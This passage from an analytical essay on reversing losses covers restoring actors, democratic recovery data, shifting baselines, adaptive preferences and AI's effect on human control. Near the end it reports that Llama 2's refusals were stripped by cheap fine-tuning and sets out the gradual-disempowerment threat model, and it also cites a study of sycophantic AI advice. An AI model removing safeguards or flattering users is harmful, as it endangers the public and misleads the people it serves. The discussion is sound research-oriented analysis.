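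When no one has both the power and the motivation to restore what was lost, someone has to give power to the people who want it restored or give powerful people a reason to want it. The volunteer lawyers in Kilwa were trying to give power to people who already wanted restoration. Under the Montreal Protocol, the threat of a trade ban on countries outside the agreement gave governments a reason to want the change.

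### How restoring actors disappear

The loss of people who would restore something is most complete when they die. The occupiers of Warsaw murdered most of the people who would have rebuilt its Jewish schools and newspapers. Dispersal is less final but can have a similar effect. Families who left Newfoundland after the cod moratorium may still want the old fishery back, but they no longer vote there or attend meetings about quotas.

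A new order can also absorb its opponents by offering them posts. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr note in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that new governments in countries such as Zambia often bring civil society groups into power. That leaves fewer people outside government to hold leaders to their promises.

Other people come to depend on what replaced the thing they lost. A family that gave up its farm for plantation wages may regret the change and still oppose closing the plantation. Hospital managers whose budgets rely on savings from AI are in a similar position, and the AI's supplier has a direct interest in keeping it in use. People who gain from a restoration can also help protect it, as makers of CFC substitutes did when they came to support the ban on CFCs.

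A group may stay large and committed but lose its bargaining power. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so staff who want to return to working without AI have less influence once AI can do their jobs. The same could happen to citizens if a state no longer needed their labour or taxes. Even if a group keeps all its members, their wish to restore what was lost can fade as they get used to living without it.

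### Poland, the Baltic states and Hebrew

Some groups have wanted to restore what they lost for generations. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland among themselves in 1795, and two years later they secretly agreed to suppress even the name of the kingdom. Poland regained independence in 1918, after 123 years. The smaller Polish states that existed in between, first under Napoleon and then under the Russian tsar, were not independent.

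Poles who wanted their own state rose against Russia in 1830 and 1863 but lacked the power to win. Afterwards, many put their effort into schools, businesses and associations. Austria allowed Polish-language universities in Kraków and Lwów, while in Russian-ruled Warsaw teachers held secret classes in private homes. Support for a Polish state also grew. In 1795 the nation had largely meant the nobility, and as late as 1846 Polish-speaking peasants in Galicia killed about a thousand nobles and estate officials instead of joining the nobles' revolt. By 1918 many peasants and workers wanted a Polish state too.

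Poles suddenly gained the power to restore their state when Russia collapsed in 1917 and Germany and Austria-Hungary lost the war a year later. They already had soldiers, political parties and a committee lobbying the Allies in Paris, so they could act within days. They achieved a functional restoration, a republic with different borders from those of the old elective monarchy.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lost their independence to the Soviet Union in 1940 and regained it in 1990 and 1991. Soviet authorities deported more than 90,000 people from the three countries in March 1949 alone and broke the armed resistance by the mid-1950s. Migration from the rest of the Soviet Union further weakened those who wanted independence. Latvians fell from about three-quarters of Latvia's population in 1935 to 52 per cent in 1989.

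The Baltic states lost their independence for only about fifty years, so many people still remembered it. The United States and several other countries never recognised the Soviet annexation, and Baltic diplomats in America kept working throughout, paid partly from assets that the US government had frozen in 1940. After Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed Soviet rule, around two million people formed a human chain across the three countries in August 1989. The failure of a coup in Moscow two years later removed the last serious obstacle to independence.

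Hebrew had stopped being an everyday spoken language by about the third century, though Jews continued to pray, study and write in it. Few of them wanted to revive it as a language for the home until the 1880s. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who moved to Jerusalem in 1881, brought up a son to speak only Hebrew, and teachers in the new Jewish settlements began teaching all subjects in it. By about 1916, some 40 per cent of Jews in Palestine named it as their main language. Millions speak it today, with many words and habits of speech that ancient speakers would not have recognised.

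By about the seventeenth century, Arabic had replaced Coptic, the last stage of the ancient Egyptian language, in daily life. Egypt still has millions of Coptic Christians. They have the language's texts, grammars and dictionaries, and their priests still use it in services. Around 1900 a teacher called Claudius Labib tried to revive Coptic and spoke it with his family, much as Ben-Yehuda had done with Hebrew, but very few others followed.

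Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again and Coptic did not, probably because more people had a practical reason to take up Hebrew. Jewish immigrants to Palestine arrived speaking Yiddish, Ladino, Arabic and other languages, so they needed a common one, and they ran their own schools. Copts already shared Arabic with each other and with their neighbours. A family that switched to Coptic would have gained little in daily life, however much it valued the language.

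In Poland and the Baltic states, power returned within a few years because the opponent collapsed, and organised groups were ready to use it. Forecasters should therefore give some weight to a group that wants to reverse a loss but cannot yet do it. Once the group has gone, a similar opportunity may pass unused.

### The restorations that failed

People remember successful restorations more easily than failed ones, which makes commitment to restoring something look more effective than it is. Supporters of the exiled Stuart kings tried for decades to put them back on the British throne, with French help and major risings in 1715 and 1745, but failed, and the direct male line died out in 1807. After American residents helped overthrow the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, more than 21,000 people signed petitions against annexation by the United States, which went ahead in 1898. A sovereignty movement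 still exists, but the kingdom has not been restored.

Suppose 100 peoples lose their independence and 60 of them keep an organised movement to regain it. Six of those 60 succeed, as does one of the 40 without a movement. The success rate is four times as high with a movement, but 90% of the peoples with one still fail. A historian who looked only at the seven successes would find a movement in six of them and might wrongly conclude that such movements usually succeed.

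To avoid this error, researchers have to list every loss of a given kind before they look at what happened next. They have done this for losses of democracy, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### How often democracies recover

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate each country's political system and combines some of the ratings into an Electoral Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the index to identify every substantial decline in democracy, or "autocratization", between 1900 and 2022. It counts a decline as reversed if a substantial rise begins within five years of the decline's end. Both the decline and the rise must be at least 0.10 on the index.

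Such a reversal followed 98 of 204 finished declines (48 per cent), and 32 of 46 since the mid-1990s (70 per cent). In 93 per cent of the reversals, the country ended up above its starting level or no more than 0.10 below it. Nord later counted 102 reversals in 198 episodes, using data up to 2023.

Using the same index, Bianchi and colleagues conclude that nearly 90 per cent of recoveries since 1994 did not last. They studied only countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back, counting a score of 0.5 or higher as democratic. They call a recovery enduring if the score falls by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. Only two recoveries since 1994 passed this test, in Malawi and Mali, and both countries stopped being democratic in the sixth year.

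| | Nord and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Declines of at least 0.10, including in autocracies | Countries that returned to democracy after authoritarian rule |
| Test | A rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years | The score falls by no more than 0.05 in the five years after recovery |
| Overall result | 98 of 204 declines reversed, 1900–2022 | – |
| Recent result | 32 of 46 declines reversed | 2 of 21 recoveries lasted |

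The percentages that Bianchi and colleagues give do not match their counts. They list 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after, and say that 81.8 per cent of the earlier ones and 10.5 per cent of the later ones lasted. But 81.8 per cent is 9 out of 11, and 10.5 per cent is 2 out of 19. Five of the 21 later recoveries ended only in 2022, too late for a five-year test. Without them, 2 of 16 lasted, or 12.5 per cent, which still supports the finding that few recent recoveries lasted. The contrast with earlier decades is less certain. If 9 of all 19 earlier recoveries lasted, the rate was 47 per cent, and the fall since then is about half as large as the one they report.

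Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) found the two sets of results more consistent than they seem. Nord and colleagues ask whether a country recovered, while Bianchi and colleagues ask whether the recovery lasted, and they count different countries. According to Bianchi and colleagues, more than half of the 68 cases in which a country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy began and ended in autocracy.

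Whether a recovery counts as failed also depends on the thresholds used. If a country's score dropped from 0.62 to 0.40, climbed back to 0.60 and then slipped to 0.54 within five years, Nord and colleagues would count a reversal and would not count the later slip of 0.06 as a new decline. Bianchi and colleagues would count a failed recovery, although the country would still be a democracy by their definition. Their test also starts where a rise has just ended, often at a high point, so some slippage is to be expected. But that was equally true before 1994, so it cannot explain why recent recoveries have done worse.

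The two results can be combined into a rough estimate. V-Dem's *U-turns* reports that democracy returned in 54 per cent of the cases where it had broken down in the past thirty years. If about one in eight of those recoveries held their level for five years, only around 7 per cent of broken democracies recovered and stayed recovered that long. The two studies use slightly different lists of countries and the one-in-eight figure rests on 16 cases, so the true share could easily be half or double that.

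### Why recoveries fail

Bianchi and colleagues' explanations fit the two conditions for a restoring actor. Some new governments want to restore what was lost but lack the power, because the previous rulers left loyalists in the courts and ministries. In Poland, voters removed the Law and Justice party from government in 2023. The Constitutional Tribunal and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, then obstructed reforms of the courts and public media. Another candidate backed by the party won the presidency in 2025. V-Dem nevertheless reported in 2026 that Poland's recovery was continuing.

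Other leaders have the power to restore what was lost but stop wanting to. Maithripala Sirisena won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers. Three years later, he dismissed the prime minister and tried to replace him with Mahinda Rajapaksa, the president voters had removed. Opponents of an authoritarian government may want its powers for themselves, and an assessor cannot easily tell in advance which ones do.

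Outside support for democracy has also shrunk. Foreign governments and international bodies were spending more than $10 billion a year on it by 2015, but several have since cut back. Some recoveries before 1994 had much stronger outside help. The Netherlands, for example, regained its democracy after Allied armies drove out the German occupiers, who had no Dutch voters to return them to power.

A democracy seems less likely to recover the longer its decline lasts. In the successful recoveries V-Dem studied, opponents halted the decline after about four years on average and reversed it after about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has broken down and returned to its former level after a decline lasting more than ten years. One would expect this if independent judges retire, journalists emigrate and opposition parties run out of members as a decline continues.

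But democracy can return after a longer gap than these figures cover. Chile's democracy ended in a coup in 1973 and came back in 1990. The new president, Patricio Aylwin, had led one of the main parties at the time of the coup. These studies don't count Chile as a reversal because its recovery started more than five years after the decline had ended. Nord and colleagues treat Ghana's move to democracy from 1992 as separate from the coup of 1981 for the same reason. If the limit for recovery were thirty years, both losses would count as harmful but recoverable.

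Authoritarian rule may not be especially stable either. Chong and Gradstein (2026), in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, find that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears once they account for historical composition. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 44 countries where democracy is declining, including 20 where it had recently improved. Where conditions alternate between loss and recovery like this, an assessor should state how long a recovery must last to count.

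### Signs that a restoring actor survives

Surveys can show how many people say they want something back, but they don't reliably predict whether anyone will act. Organisations, money, recruits, legal standing and leverage are easier to observe. The table applies these signs to a profession that may want to recover its ability to work without AI.

| Sign | What to check | Warning sign among radiologists |
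|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Whether a group meets and makes plans for restoration | The professional body has closed its committee on unaided reading |
| Funding | Whether those who gain from the loss could cut off its money | AI suppliers pay for most of its training and conferences |
| Recruits | How many members joined in the past five years | Nearly all the members who want unaided reading are close to retirement |
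| Legal standing | Whether the group can sue, vote on the matter or set binding rules | Hospitals can ignore its standards |
| Leverage | What the group can withhold, and who would miss it | Hospitals can report scans without a radiologist's signature |

Trends are more informative than a single measurement. A campaign with 500 members whose average age rises by a year every year is recruiting almost nobody, even if its membership has not yet fallen. Governments sometimes deliberately speed up this decline. In 30 of the 44 countries where V-Dem finds democracy declining, the authorities are repressing civil society, which includes many of the groups that might reverse democracy's decline.

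Legal standing can outlast every other sign. It takes little effort to maintain, and it can become useful again if circumstances change, as it did for the Baltic states. But Baltic diplomats in Washington had maintained their countries' legal standing for half a century without being able to remove any Soviet troops, so an assessor who finds a group with a strong legal claim still has to ask what the group could do to enforce it.

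## Shifting baselines and adaptive preferences

People can stop wanting to restore something even when nobody represses them or buys them off. Some never learn that conditions were once better, because each generation treats what it first knew as normal, a pattern called a *shifting baseline*. Others know what they lack but have adjusted their wants to what they can get, which philosophers call an *adaptive preference*. In both cases the complaints stop while the loss remains, so an assessor who relies on complaints may wrongly conclude that society has recovered.

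### Forgetting between generations and within one life

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described shifting baselines in a one-page essay in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measured change against the stocks they found at the start of their careers. Their successors started with smaller stocks, took those as normal, and so set their recovery targets too low. Pauly thought old anecdotes could help correct this. For example, a colleague's grandfather had complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, where tuna later all but disappeared.

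Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2 per cent a year. A scientist with a thirty-year career sees it fall by about 45 per cent. After three successive careers of that length, it has fallen by 84 per cent. But the third scientist started when the stock was already down to 30 per cent of its original size, and might call a return to that level a full recovery.

In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two forms of this forgetting. In *generational amnesia*, older people do not pass on what they knew, so younger people can judge only by their own experience. In *personal amnesia*, people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now.

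Generational amnesia seems to have affected fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish stocks had fallen steeply over sixty years. In a study published in 2005, researchers surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species as the young ones did, and four times as many depleted fishing grounds. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs. A longer career offers more chances of an exceptional day, so part of that gap would exist even in a stable fishery. But few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

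Adults can also adjust within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week, and compared the temperature with the county's average for that week in the 1980s. People wrote more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But after more than five consecutive years of the same unusual cold, people in a county no longer remarked on it. They seemed to stop remarking on unusual heat even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. Their sense of normal weather appeared to be based on the weather of two to eight years earlier.

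Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, even though people had stopped talking about the weather. The researchers could measure only what people wrote, so some people may have remembered the old climate well but found the new one too familiar to mention.

A baseline that shifts within a few years can hide a slow change of any size. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year, and its residents take the average of the weather two to eight years ago as normal. That average is five years behind, so each year seems 0.25°C warmer than normal. After forty years the town has warmed by 2°C, but that gap is still 0.25°C. The apparent change depends on the rate of change and the baseline's lag, not on the total change. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimate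 of the baseline to climate projections with high emissions, they found that Americans would experience temperatures as cooler than normal in 26 per cent of years this century.

### Telling a shifted baseline from a real absence of change

If older people report a decline and younger people don't, the young may be unaware of it or the old may be idealising the past. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only with a record that does not depend on memory. Asking people of different ages or lengths of experience then helps identify the kind of error.

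| What independent records show | What people report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Older people report it, younger people do not | Generational amnesia |
| Decline | People who lived through it report no change | Personal amnesia, or they never noticed |
| No change | Older people report a decline | False memory |
| No change | Nobody reports a change | Accurate perception |

To separate the two explanations in the second row, researchers need to know what the same people said years earlier. If someone complained about a decline at the time but now denies that it happened, they have forgotten it.

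Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people perceive environmental change. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older or more experienced people had the higher baseline. But every study questioned people at a single point in time, and most gave no detailed record of past conditions at the site. About 80 per cent of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others in primary industries. Soga and Gaston think false memories are unlikely to explain much of the pattern, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. They are less sure that publication bias can be ruled out, since fisheries researchers who found no age difference may not have published.

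Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, compared official data with the perceptions of 1,018 people surveyed about Qunli New Town, a district of Harbin, China, where the environment had deteriorated and then improved. The number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. A resident who arrived in 2000 would have seen the number almost double, while one who had lived there since the 1970s would have seen a net loss of 15.

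Most respondents judged the direction of change correctly. How much they knew depended on how long they had known the area. Age made no significant difference, so it can be a poor stand-in for experience where many people have moved in recently. Respondents who got their information from state-run television knew less about the area's earlier condition, so some errors probably came from what people had been told rather than from forgetting.

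Researchers have less evidence that a shifted baseline weakens people's wish to restore what was lost. Jones, Turvey and colleagues looked for this effect in public attitudes to British birds in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020). Older participants were more likely to know how house sparrows and tree pipits were declining and to support conserving them, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). Older people may also care more about birds for other reasons. Among environmental managers in Britain, experience made no significant difference to the bird numbers they considered a suitable target. That would make sense if managers rely more on written counts than on memory.

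### The fox and the grapes

Someone can remember a loss accurately and still stop minding it. In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, cannot reach them, and declares them too green to eat. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), called preferences formed this way adaptive.

Elster criticised utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox in the fable loses nothing if someone keeps him from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his opinion cannot justify keeping them from him.

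The philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that Elster's definition is narrow, because it covers only people who wanted something before they found they could not have it. Elster also separates adaptive preferences from those people learn through experience. Learned preferences usually last, while adaptive ones tend to change back when circumstances do, as with someone who prefers the city while living there and the country after moving. One possible test of which kind of preference someone has is therefore whether it reverses.

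The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction. One of his examples, reproduced in course notes from Pomona College, is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were especially deprived in health and nutrition. A government guided by satisfaction would have given widowers priority for medical care. The notes caution against taking the figures at face value, and a widow might well have felt ill without telling an official.

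Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. These women do not fit Elster's definition, because they had not given up an earlier desire for clean water. They had known no other way to live, so their case is closer to a shifted baseline.

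Nussbaum argues that if preferences are the only guide, we must conclude that people who do not ask for clean water do not need it. She would start instead from a list of what every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health. She still considers what people want, and it matters to her that the women would not choose to go back. She also does not think all adaptation is bad. Children who wish they could fly like birds soon drop the idea, and are probably better off for it.

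### Khader's warning

The philosopher Serene Khader worries that this reasoning lets outsiders dismiss what deprived people say. Her *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009) argued that there are deep problems with treating adaptive preferences as not truly a person's own. Her later book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, defines them as preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that formed in conditions unfavourable to it. There must also be reason to think the person might change them after examining them and experiencing better conditions.

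Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They mistake a choice between bad options for what the person really wants. They overlook trade-offs, as when a woman accepts the risk of HIV because she could lose her husband's income and her physical safety if she refused him. They also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. To avoid these mistakes, Khader proposes that outsiders work with the people concerned to determine what needs to change.

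The reviewer objects that it is confusing to call a woman's preferences adaptive when she has chosen sensibly among bad options, because nothing is wrong with her preferences. The objection is fair, and it matters for forecasting because someone who puts up with a loss but would take the thing back if offered it still wants it restored. An assessor who records them as content will overlook a person who might help restore what was lost.

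### When people know what was lost and prefer the present

The hardest case to judge is when a later generation knows what was lost and prefers what it has. Most Copts know that their ancestors spoke Coptic, but few want to speak it at home. This could mean that the disappearance of Coptic as an everyday language is no longer a loss, or that the loss became complete when people stopped wanting the language back.

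One can argue that a loss ends once nobody values the missing thing, because a loss is a shortfall in something people value. Every generation drops some of its parents' ways, and few accountants miss adding up columns by hand. On this view, anyone who insisted on restoring such practices would be imposing the tastes of past generations on people who don't share them.

One can also argue that the loss is complete. The change that caused it also shaped the people who now judge it, so their approval is weak evidence that the loss has ended. If approval were enough to end a loss, those who caused it could escape responsibility by waiting for people to accept it, or by using schools to teach children to approve.

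Both answers lead to the forecast that nobody will restore what was lost, because nobody wants it. They differ on whether anyone has a reason to try. To decide between them, it helps to ask whether people know the alternative, whether they could have chosen it, and whether they would keep their view after trying it.

| | Do they know the alternative? | Could they have chosen it? | Would they keep their view after trying it? |
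|---|---|---|---|
| The fox | Yes | No | Untested |
| The women in Andhra Pradesh, before the programme | No | No | No, their view changed |
| Young fishers in the Gulf of California | Mostly not | No | Untested |
| Copts who speak Arabic | Yes, from texts and church services | As a family, but hardly as a community | Largely untested |

If the answer to all three questions is yes, that is good evidence that the loss has ended for the people concerned. If any answer is no, their contentment does not settle the matter, though the loss may still have ended. The young fishers, for example, might turn out to prefer a different job to a sea full of grouper.

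The second question is harder than it looks, because some alternatives exist only if many people choose them together. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others at their university stayed on it. But the students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Anyone who looked only at their individual choices would have concluded that they were glad TikTok existed.

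A trial can also change people's preferences. Someone who spends a year without a system may get used to not having it, and prefer being without it for that reason alone. Researchers can check for this by running the trial in both directions. Suppose 100 people who are used to AI advice spend a year without it, while 100 who aren't spend a year with it. If 80 in each group end up preferring whatever they had last, they have mostly adapted. If 80 in each group prefer having the advice, their preference probably reflects something they learned about it.

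Even if the answer to all three questions is yes, this shows only what the present generation has lost. Their children may want something different, so keeping the knowledge that would let them choose it has option value.

### Growing up with AI

Nobody has yet grown up entirely with AI that can hold a conversation. A child who was ten when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is now fourteen. Research from 2025 and 2026 therefore covers people who remember life before these systems, or who can easily ask someone who does.

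Young people who use AI for company still know what human company is like. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once. About a third of those users found the conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends, but 80 per cent spent more time with friends than with the AI. Their opinion deserves some weight because they can compare the two, though it would deserve less if they had hardly any friends.

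Khader's warning also applies here. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because the school has no counsellor has not shown a preference for chatbots. Adults may also mistake unfamiliar companionship for deprivation. A survey could help distinguish these cases by asking teenagers what they would choose if a sympathetic person were available at the same time.

Trials of AI companionship have so far been too short to answer the third question, and they have made the wrong comparison. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it most also reported more loneliness and less contact with other people, but lonely people may use it more. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but had no group without a chatbot, so participants could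 not say how they would have liked going without one.

People's satisfaction with advice can be misleading even when they know the alternative. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 AI models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use that AI again. A generation that grew up with such advice might sincerely prefer it to a friend's candour, but that preference would be weak evidence of which was better for them.

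People may also misjudge what they could do without AI. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people scored higher with AI than they did afterwards on their own, so anyone who judged their ability by the first score would have overestimated it. Young professionals who have always had an AI assistant could make the same mistake about their whole profession. For example, if every colleague they know reads scans poorly without AI, they will think this is normal.

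The evidence is thinnest for decision-making. Researchers would need to ask people who have lived for years under AI decisions about matters such as school places or welfare benefits whether they would rather have an official decide. Few people have lived that way long enough for their sense of normal to change. Nobody has measured how quickly that change would happen. The five years that Moore and colleagues found for the weather may be a poor guide to institutions.

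### Records, preserved examples and trials

Records are the easiest remedy, but people have to make them before the baseline moves. Papworth's study of birds in an English village led to the same advice, that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring because time can warp memories (Imperial College London, *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, 2009). A hospital could test how well its radiologists read scans unaided each year and publish the results. It could also record now what score it would consider unacceptable. Managers in 2036 may think a low score is normal, but they would have to explain why their predecessors considered it unacceptable.

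People don't necessarily care about a loss because it has been recorded. Soga and Gaston note that giving people information about past environments often has a limited and short-lived effect. They think the most direct remedy is to restore some places, even if only locally, so that people can experience them. Contact alone may not be enough, since Gao and colleagues found that people knew more about nature if they took an interest in it and spent longer on each visit.

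For skills and institutions, a preserved example could be a clinic that still works without AI or a town where officials decide who gets a benefit. The example has to be fair, because if a government keeps human decisions only in its poorest office, with half the staff it needs, visitors will conclude that human decisions are slow and bad. Choosing the office by lottery and funding it as well as the others would avoid this.

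A periodic trial without the system lets far more people make the comparison. The closest large precedent is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), for which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The group reported slightly higher well-being, and afterwards they used Facebook less and wanted less money to give it up again. Their earlier choices had therefore overstated how much they would value Facebook after trying life without it. Four weeks is long enough to learn what life without Facebook is like but too short to relearn a skill, so a person who gives up AI advice for a month may experience only the difficult beginning.

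Trials of working without AI should therefore last long enough for people to regain their skills, and should involve whole groups when working without AI depends on others doing the same. A school could, for instance, teach one full term a year without AI and ask pupils before and after which arrangement they prefer. In medicine, a trial may expose patients to worse care, so doctors might have to work unaided first and then let the AI check their results before anyone acts on them. The first trials should start soon, while participants can still learn from colleagues who remember how to do the work unaided.

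## Loss of collective human control through AI

The head of a school can decide to switch off its AI for a term and then switch it back on. People lose collective control when nobody acting for them can make such decisions any more, either about their institutions' goals or the tasks AI systems do within them.

### Released model weights

Developers have already permanently lost one small kind of control, over models whose *weights* they have published. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can correct a fault, block a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer cannot correct that copy, block its users or withdraw it.

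In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not delete copies on private computers.

Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model, and each is 99 per cent likely to delete it when asked. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and a single surviving copy is enough to supply everyone again. Even if all 1,000 deleted their copies, nobody could verify it. The loss is therefore very close to strictly irreversible.

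Publishing the weights also gives up the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can undo this with further training. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported removing nearly all the refusals from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200.

People can still restore much of the safety they had before the release. Software makers can repair the flaws that a model helps attackers find, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and developers can agree to test later models more thoroughly before publishing them. How complete this functional restoration is depends on what the model can do. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails becomes less of a threat as filters improve, but one that helped a novice make a dangerous virus would remain a threat until people had a defence against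 the virus.

The permanence of a release also has benefits. A hospital that runs a published model on its own computers does not have to worry that the supplier will withdraw it.

A parliament that lets AI decide who receives a benefit can in principle take that decision back, but it is much harder to predict whether it would.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps.

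They begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. History has many examples of institutions that enslaved or murdered people.

The second step is that institutions serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

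Their best evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get their revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxing their people. These states tend to be less responsive to their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

In the third step, AI replaces human work, so institutions need people less and people have less influence over them. Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on work. If half of all workers strike, it loses a quarter of its revenue while the strike lasts. If taxes on AI companies' profits later replace most of those taxes, and work supplies only a tenth of revenue, the same strike reduces revenue by only 5 per cent. The government may also have automated police that will not refuse to break up the strike.

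The fourth step is that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, companies test and adjust online content to make it more addictive, and AI could find people's weaknesses much faster.

Fifth, when people lose influence in one domain, they become less able to correct such losses in others. The tobacco industry used its profits to sway governments and public attitudes for decades. Attempts to correct a loss can also move the problem to another domain. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI, people depend on the state instead of employers, and the state no longer needs them for tax revenue.

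The sixth step is the conclusion that people will eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes if these losses reinforce one another. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but no longer decide where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food or land because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice, because output would be growing and public services might be improving.

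Competition drives the loss of human control to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officers and planners may fall behind its rivals. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to do without AI later. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of control.

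### Objections and replies

The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps, which are open to counterexamples. A state can evidently go on serving people whose labour it does not need. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments take great care not to offend them. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy.

Norway was a democracy with strong courts and parties long before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens' work. Pensioners no longer work, but they live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old. Neither example shows what happens when a state needs hardly anyone's labour. They suggest, however, that institutions may keep serving people for a long time if they are in good condition when the state stops needing most people's work.

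*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether anyone has established the first step, that civilisation is still organised around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. If so, the baseline is lower than Kulveit and colleagues assume, and AI would be responsible for less of the total loss. People would still have something to lose, since states and companies that need them have at least had to keep them alive and able to work.

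Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out politics. In the scenario, every effect of AI makes the next one worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed how others used them. Jedlička expects such reactions to open other paths or reverse the slide, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

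Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but reply that companies will use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, and that competition will remove those who hold back. This explains why resistance might fail but does not show that it will. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as the expected outcome of present trends. It is less reassuring if people react late, because strikes and mass protests work best while employers and governments still need the people taking part. Whoever controls the most capable AI could also win a conflict.

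Another objection is that change has been slow so far. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a lecture at Harvard that people who expect AI to take over society's institutions would have predicted much more unemployment by now, had they known what today's systems can do. He admitted that this optimism could prove wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

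The slow start is evidence against the most rapid forecasts. It is weaker evidence against the argument itself, because Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task. In that model, employment is high and wages are good in the years before the loss.

### How long AI could make a regime last

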